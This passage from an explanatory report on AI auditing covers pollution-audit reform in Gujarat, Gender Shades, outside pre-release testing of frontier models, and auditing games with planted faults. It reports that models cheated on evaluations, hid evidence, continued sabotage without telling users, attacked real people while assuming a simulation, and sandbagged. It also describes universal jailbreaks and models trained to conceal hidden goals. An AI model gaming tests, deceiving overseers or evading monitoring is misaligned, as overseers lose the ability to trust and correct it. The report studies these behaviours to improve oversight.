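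Across all the pollutants, about 56 per cent of readings at these plants were truly within the limits, but auditors reported another 29 per cent as compliant. Under the new system, this excess fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was randomly assigned to than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. For particulates, auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14 per cent there.

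About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28 per cent. J-PAL reports that both air and water pollution fell, but the paper finds a clear reduction only in water pollution. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. As a result, the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

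This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting. A few very high readings at plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, since those plants had past violations and other high readings.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also give a good argument for keeping the four changes together. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone repeats the measurements. And an auditor assigned at random will skip the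 measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. Software now matches auditors to plants across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

### How far the result carries to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but two of the four changes don't depend on what the auditor measures. A regulator or an industry body could collect a fixed fee from AI companies and assign their certifiers. The main obstacle would be a shortage of qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while very few organisations can examine a frontier model. Companies would also object to revealing their secrets to an assessor they hadn't chosen, though confidentiality rules and a right to reject competitors could address much of this concern.

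Repeating the auditor's work is harder. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the same particulate limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre applies to both. Some AI audits come close to this. An inspector in New York could recalculate an impact ratio from the employer's records and would quickly expose an invented figure. A second team could also rerun a test on the same version of an agent with the same settings, but it would have to accept the original auditor's choice of test, which may be the weakest part of the audit.

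An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may not produce a measurement that a second auditor can repeat. Two competent auditors can read the same risk assessment and honestly disagree about whether it is adequate. If their pay depended on agreement, as it did in Gujarat, each would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other. An auditor who noticed an unusual danger could lose money for reporting it. So assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally seem worth trying now, but accuracy bonuses should probably wait until there are measurements that different assessors can reproduce.

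Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of them at least once. A company that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may lose customers, but it can usually keep selling the same product. Making auditors more honest might therefore improve their reports without making AI safer.

### Audits nobody commissioned

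Some auditors work without a client, which avoids the problem of being paid by the company they audit. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its version as Face++. Anyone could buy access online, so the researchers didn't need the companies' permission.

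They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each person's sex and skin type. Existing collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well overall while failing on everyone else. No product was wrong more than 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent.

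Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, first study | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
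| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved greatly within about a year, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates like those the named companies had started with. Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, but this was not a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too, from a worse position. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so it can't rule out that some companies had tuned their products to this kind of picture.

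Amazon objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses a person's traits, and that their results didn't measure the accuracy of facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. The distinction is correct, and it limits what the study can establish about uses such as police searches. But it doesn't excuse a 31 per cent error rate in a product Amazon was selling for the purpose tested.

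Uncommissioned audits have limits. Buolamwini and Gebru needed a product they could buy and photographs with known answers. They could not have audited Amsterdam's welfare model this way, because only the city could run it on applicants' records. Researchers also choose their targets according to interest and funding, so some companies go unexamined and feel no pressure, as the results for Amazon and Kairos suggest. The companies that acted on the findings did not have to. They did so because the results were embarrassing and, at least for Microsoft and Megvii, the problems were evidently fixable.

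Testing of face recognition has since become more regular. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs developers' algorithms on collections of images that the developers can't see, and names the developers when it publishes the results. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* report on demographic effects (2019) covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others. The best algorithms had much smaller differences.

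Developers don't hire one of several competing examiners here, and every algorithm takes the same test. But developers choose whether to take part and which version to submit, so a police force can't assume that the product it buys will perform as well as the one tested. Of the companies whose software *Gender Shades* tested, IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed people's gender.

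### Making assessors a profession

Another proposed remedy is to turn AI assessment into a profession, with qualifications and a code of conduct, as accountancy has. Lara Groves, who also led the interviews with New York's bias auditors, studied this idea with two colleagues from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, testing, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience in managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each, and about who should certify assessors. Some also feared that written standards would limit audits to what the standards mention.

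The study recommends separate qualifications for different kinds of AI system, since someone who assesses credit models may know little about social media. It also recommends that standards and training show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability. Where no law requires an audit, appealing to those priorities may be the only way to sell one, but it also encourages assessors to think of the audited company as a customer they have to please.

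The glossary in *Going pro?* defines a third party as a reviewer with no contract with the audited company, a stricter definition than most of the industry uses. By that definition, a certifier that a company hires for ISO/IEC 42001 is a second party. Companies would presumably dislike that label, but customers would learn from it that the company hired its own certifier.

Qualifications would help customers tell skilled assessors from unskilled ones, which they can't easily do now. Qualifications would do less to prevent leniency. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and knew how to measure pollution, but the threat of losing their approval had not kept them honest. A professional body or state registration scheme would need a way to detect bad audits before it could punish the auditors.

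The British government has treated assurance partly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent assessors are a relatively small part of this market.

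The roadmap proposes a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for assessors and guidance on the information they need from the companies they assess. It also promises £11 million for new assurance methods. The guidance on information may be the most useful part, because New York's auditors often struggled to get data from vendors. None of these measures would stop a company from choosing its own assessor. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so its successor will have to decide how much of the plan to carry out.

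## Outside testing of frontier models before release

Some outside testers question AI models before release, sometimes weeks before the public can use them. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for signs that a model would deceive or work against the people using it. An auditor, by contrast, can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 without putting any questions to its model.

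### Who tests, and on what terms

Two of the best-known testers are private organisations. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how much work AI agents can do without help. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Two others are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models' dangerous abilities, safeguards and tendency to sabotage, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focuses on national security.

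All four depend on the developers' cooperation. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that it can also measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so the public may never see some of the results.

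Donors fund METR, but AI companies supply model access and the tokens (units of use) that its tests consume. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

A developer can also refuse outside testing. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Reports followed later that month that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). UK AISI can still test a model after launch, but its findings then come too late to change the safeguards before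 people use the model.

Outside tests are a minority of the evaluations that developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Developers did 68 per cent of these evaluations internally and funded some of the outside evaluators.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on 26 June 2026, and METR (2026) published its evaluation the same day. METR mainly assessed whether Sol could carry out AI research and development without people, since a company could then lose much of its control over how its next models were developed. The criterion was the "Critical" level of ability in AI self-improvement, as defined in OpenAI's safety framework.

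OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. METR used both through an interface and could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to an earlier risk questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues expect roughly this access at AAL-1, the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels.

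METR gave Sol software tasks and compared its successes with how long each task takes a skilled person. METR used this to estimate Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works.

Sol cheated during METR's testing. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR was using to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software, and METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

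| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting those attempts as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding them removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

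METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the test was supposed to provide. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under examination, and the long-term trend can't show whether Sol departs from it.

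METR focused more on what Sol could do than on what it tended to do, but noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In the incidents OpenAI had shared, Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed the misbehaviour, since this meant OpenAI would probably catch something worse.

That argument works for misbehaviour that is about as easy to see. A model that successfully hid its aims would look the same from outside as one with nothing to hide. METR accepts this, and writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. It adds that testing before release cannot settle whether models are learning to evade the monitoring, because settling that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

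METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that the review was only meant to protect secrets, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". However, earlier in 2026, OpenAI and three other developers gave METR private information for a different report without requiring METR to get their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

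### The same model in OpenAI's system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release on 9 July, summarizes METR's report in one paragraph with a link. The paragraph correctly states that Sol cheated unusually often, that METR distrusted the measurement, and that METR didn't think Sol could automate AI research. It omits the three estimates and the warning about oversight. It adds OpenAI's explanation that the cheating may come from training the model to follow instructions and persist. This may be true, but METR's test didn't establish it.

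The card also summarises UK AISI's tests of whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. The institute found no confirmed sabotage in ordinary tasks. When it placed Sol partway through work where sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of runs, the same share as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In 76 per cent of those runs, Sol discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't mention it to the user, so an evaluator who could read only the final answers would have missed it.

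Apollo Research found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Apollo also tested for sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose to hide an ability. Sol's accuracy didn't fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions incorrectly.

METR found more cheating in Sol than in any earlier public model, whereas UK AISI recorded attempts to cheat in 12 per cent of Sol's samples in its cybersecurity tests, against 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. Both results can be correct, because the tasks differed and, as METR notes, the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Customers cannot infer from either result how often Sol will cheat on their own work.

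### What the findings changed

Some outside findings clearly changed the product. From 3 June, four private organisations spent more than a month attacking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get forbidden help on many different requests. OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and see how its filters labelled each attempt, which a real attacker could not do. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as the results came in, and reports that it had dealt with every finding before launch.

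In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had tested its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It said the researchers had access to early safeguards and internal security information, and that their findings informed changes to its defences.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its attacks on the GPT-5.6 safeguards, often within hours. Some allowed the model to work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, and it released the models although UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

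OpenAI's argument for doing so was that an attacker needs many successful steps to cause severe harm, and that it had put barriers at each of them. It also believed the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them against well-defended targets, so wide access would help defenders. An outsider can't easily judge whether these arguments outweighed what UK AISI had found. The finding would have been easier to act on if OpenAI and UK AISI had agreed in advance how many hours of expert effort the safeguards had to withstand.

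According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began the release with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and had disclosed their participation to the government. The request came after OpenAI had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to officials. It was not necessarily a response to anything a tester had found.

### How often companies respond

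Stephen Casper, who also led the work on black-box access, and three colleagues tried to measure responses across the whole field. Their Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

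The team classified 211 findings as adverse. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the team's predefined criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 per cent. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

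The 86 per cent of warnings counted as having no response include any that a company fixed without saying so, so companies did not necessarily ignore them all. Companies have a decent reason to keep quiet about security fixes, since the details can help attackers. OpenAI says it dealt with everything the four private organisations found. That may be entirely true, but readers can't match particular repairs to particular findings. The sample also excludes findings that developers never allowed testers to publish.

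The Belfer Center team concludes more narrowly that there is little public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is still a serious problem, because a hospital or bank that reads about a dangerous flaw in a model usually can't find out whether the flaw is still there. The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggest borrowing formal procedures for companies to respond, make repairs and have the repairs verified.

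### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers find nothing wrong. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the testers pick *n* uses independently and at random, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers who see no failures in *n* tests can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would pass all *n* tests less than one time in 20.

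If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular model may handle a million requests very quickly. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A rate of 0.1 per cent would be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon.

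A test of this size can easily miss a real problem. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies in ChatGPT would violate its harassment policy. If that is right, 3,000 randomly chosen replies would contain no violation about 77 per cent of the time.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, they have 3,000 tests. But if the model treats all versions of a question alike, the testers learn about as much as they would from 30 tests, and the bound is close to 10 per cent.

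The tests must also resemble real use. If 1 per cent of real requests are in a language the testers never tried, and the model fails on half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5 per cent, five times the supposed limit. More tests in the other languages would not reveal this, however many the testers ran.

Most safety tests don't resemble ordinary use. Ordinary requests rarely cause trouble, so testers write difficult ones to find faults faster. The results therefore don't show how often a model fails in everyday use. OpenAI says that error rates on its own challenging prompts don't represent average traffic.

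For the harassment estimate, OpenAI used a method that better reflects real use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies that broke its rules. When it tried the same procedure with GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The method covers only text conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it can't show how a conversation with the new model would have developed from the beginning. Still, it's a much better way to estimate failures than a list of invented questions. To use it, an outside tester would need access to customers' conversations or would have to send tests for the company to run, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam.

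Even perfectly representative tests are weak evidence of how a model will handle attackers, who don't choose requests at random. They search for requests that work and then use them repeatedly. A model could pass 3,000 ordinary tests and still have a jailbreak that an expert finds in an afternoon.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside testing makes the public prove that a model is dangerous, when the company ought to prove that it is safe. It cites UK AISI's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The objection is partly right, since passing a few thousand tests can't rule out a rare catastrophe. Testing is still useful because a single confirmed failure can be enough to show that a safeguard doesn't work, but the absence of such a failure shouldn't be treated as permission to release.

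Six days after releasing its next flagship model, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledging that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Models that recognise a test

A test may also fail to resemble real use because the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". UK AISI saw signs of it in 3.2 per cent of Sol's runs in the ordinary sabotage tests and in 9 per cent of its runs in tests where sabotage had already begun. The institute urged caution about the low sabotage rates partly for this reason.

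How often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests Sol mentioned that it might be facing an alignment evaluation in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. When it did seem to notice a test, it was often wrong about the purpose. In one sandbagging assessment, it completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70 per cent of samples.

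In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce examined a related ability, whether models change their behaviour according to who appears to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Anthropic's Claude models with 280 user identities: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Each identity appeared in places where Claude's coding tool normally stores such information, including the user's email address and a memory file.

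The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. The researchers compared each person's average results with those of the ordinary Americans.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and refused borderline requests about equally often. The shifts in confidence and grading are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they would hardly change the verdict of most safety tests.

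A few individuals had larger effects. When the user was presented as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. The invented employees moved Claude's confidence and grades in the same direction as their famous counterparts, but by less. A tester who logs in with a well-known organisation's email address might therefore see slightly different behaviour than an ordinary customer would.

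Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment, Claude's visible reasoning mentioned a recognised user in only 0.84 per cent of trials and a possible evaluation in 1.5 per cent. Older models had mentioned the user much more often. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, on a remedy: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

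The study changed who was asking, not whether the conversation was a test, so it didn't directly measure evaluation awareness. It also found nothing plainly harmful. But it matters to auditors because it shows that a model can respond to a detail the tester considers irrelevant without any sign of this in its reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

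A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes it is being tested can do real damage.

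Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. This would avoid many of the clues present in an artificial test. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. For example, a tester may need to know whether a model would help with a rare and terrible crime before any customer asks it to.

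## Experiments that test auditors with planted faults

In an ordinary audit, auditors can't tell how many faults they missed, because nobody knows how many there were. To test auditors, some researchers train a hidden flaw into a model, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is and see whether they find it. Airports can test baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending fake weapons through the scanner.

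Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people, and they call the test an "auditing game". Because they planted the fault themselves, they can check an auditor's answer against the truth, much as the engineers in Gujarat checked the pollution readings. If auditors find 70 of 100 planted faults, their detection rate is 70 per cent. If the game also includes sound models, researchers can measure false alarms too.

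### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and an audit finds 70 per cent of these faults and never raises a false alarm. It catches 70 faulty models and gives clean reports to the other 30 and to all 900 sound ones. Of the 930 models with clean reports, 30 are faulty, so a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to 3.2 per cent. If the audit found only 35 per cent of the faults, the chance after a clean report would be 6.7 per cent.

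False alarms make both verdicts less reliable. If the first audit also flags one in five sound models, it flags 250 models, of which only 70 are faulty. A company that failed such an audit could reasonably doubt the result.

A second audit helps if it finds faults that the first missed. If it independently catches 70 per cent of the 30 faulty models that remain, only 9 of the 909 models with two clean reports are faulty. But a second team that uses the same methods may miss the same faults, in which case its clean report provides no further evidence.

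The 10 per cent in this example is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for models on the market. Auditing games can measure only the rates of detection and false alarms.

### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human approval. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them for high scores without giving people better answers. Marks and colleagues planted a fault by training a model to pursue this goal and conceal it.

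*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. The model first learned about 52 supposed flaws in reward models from invented documents. These flaws included rewarding film recommendations and needless decimal places. The model then practised exploiting most of the flaws. Finally, the researchers trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the secret. As a check, they left a few flaws out of the practice stage. In the replication, the model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

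Four teams of people investigated the original model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate "features", some of which match recognisable topics. Marks and colleagues also tried prompting the model to write as someone other than the assistant. One version of the prompt revealed something about the reward-model flaws in 1.2 per cent of samples, and another did so in 11.4 per cent. Even at the lower rate, 100 samples would include at least one such disclosure about 70 per cent of the time, though the auditor would still have to notice it.

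All four teams examined the same model, so the game measured how many teams could find one fault. Three of the four succeeded, but that 75 per cent is not an estimate of the share of faults a team would find. Even for this fault, the result is compatible with a true success rate among similar teams of anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

Four teams are also too few to show how much access matters. If one team has less access than the other three and exactly one team fails, there is a one in four chance that it will be the team with less access, even if access makes no difference. That team's failure would prove that competent people with that much access can miss the fault, but not that more access would have helped them find it. Testing that would take many more teams.

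### Auditors that can play again

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and read its internal activity solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

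Anthropic found that reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. Few outside auditors have access to either. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues proposed for frontier audits, an auditor gets full access to both only at AAL-3, the second-highest level. The 42 per cent may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent.

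They built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had already named, and its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 per cent of runs. The other held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Testing for a fault that someone has described is much easier than discovering one nobody has thought of. The hidden-objective game tests discovery, which is also most of what the public would want from a safety audit.

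One model with one fault is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for AuditBench, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering the user, inventing citations and covertly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing it. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

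| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Runs that identified the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another automated tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| A helper that gave the model many pieces of plain text to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's side of conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
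| A helper that wrote the first words of the model's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Results varied widely around the averages. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the same audit would therefore mostly find the same faults. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this, but the helper that had the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

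How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success rate about as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The scoring was generous because the agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. A real audit report with one correct accusation and nine wrong ones would be of little use. Every model also had a fault, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could recognize a model without one, and the agent's success rates can't be used directly in the calculation for a clean report. Today's best agents are far more capable than Haiku 4.5, though, and would presumably find more faults.

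Some of the misses may also be weak evidence against the auditor, because the planted fault barely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench models, apparently from a smaller set built on the Chinese model Qwen 3 14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen model did. In a real model, however, a rare fault could still be serious.

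### Games that include sound models

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a harder test of human auditors. The study concerned sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which can lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests than they could have. The team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages mid-answer, to provoke false alarms. A second team of three or four people then had to identify the underperforming models.

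A month later, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two that had no such training.

| Game | What the auditors could use | Time | Faulty models caught | Sound models cleared |
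|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, practice game | Transcripts and prompting | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| UK institute, main game, first phase | The same, plus the model's internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| UK institute, main game, second phase | Permission to train the models further | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Anthropic, saboteurs | Conversations generated by an automated agent | 2 hours | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

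In the first phase of the UK institute's main game, the auditors said they were confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was one of the two underperformers. They put the chance of underperformance above 90 per cent for each of the three sound models, although they probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confidence. One of the sound models was essentially a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, made to look larger. They expected more from a model of that apparent size, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

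In the second phase, the auditors trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. This method exposed the underperformer they had missed and cleared one of the sound models. But they ran out of time to try it on every kind of task, and they stopped suspecting the other underperformer, which they had caught in the first phase.

Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the method would have restored full performance in both. The method also raised the scores of some models that were not holding back, in one case by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. It is therefore better at restoring performance than at detecting which models are holding back. A developer can apply it to every model before measuring dangerous abilities, without knowing which ones are holding back. It is harder to apply to open-ended work, where perfect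 answers to train on are hard to write.

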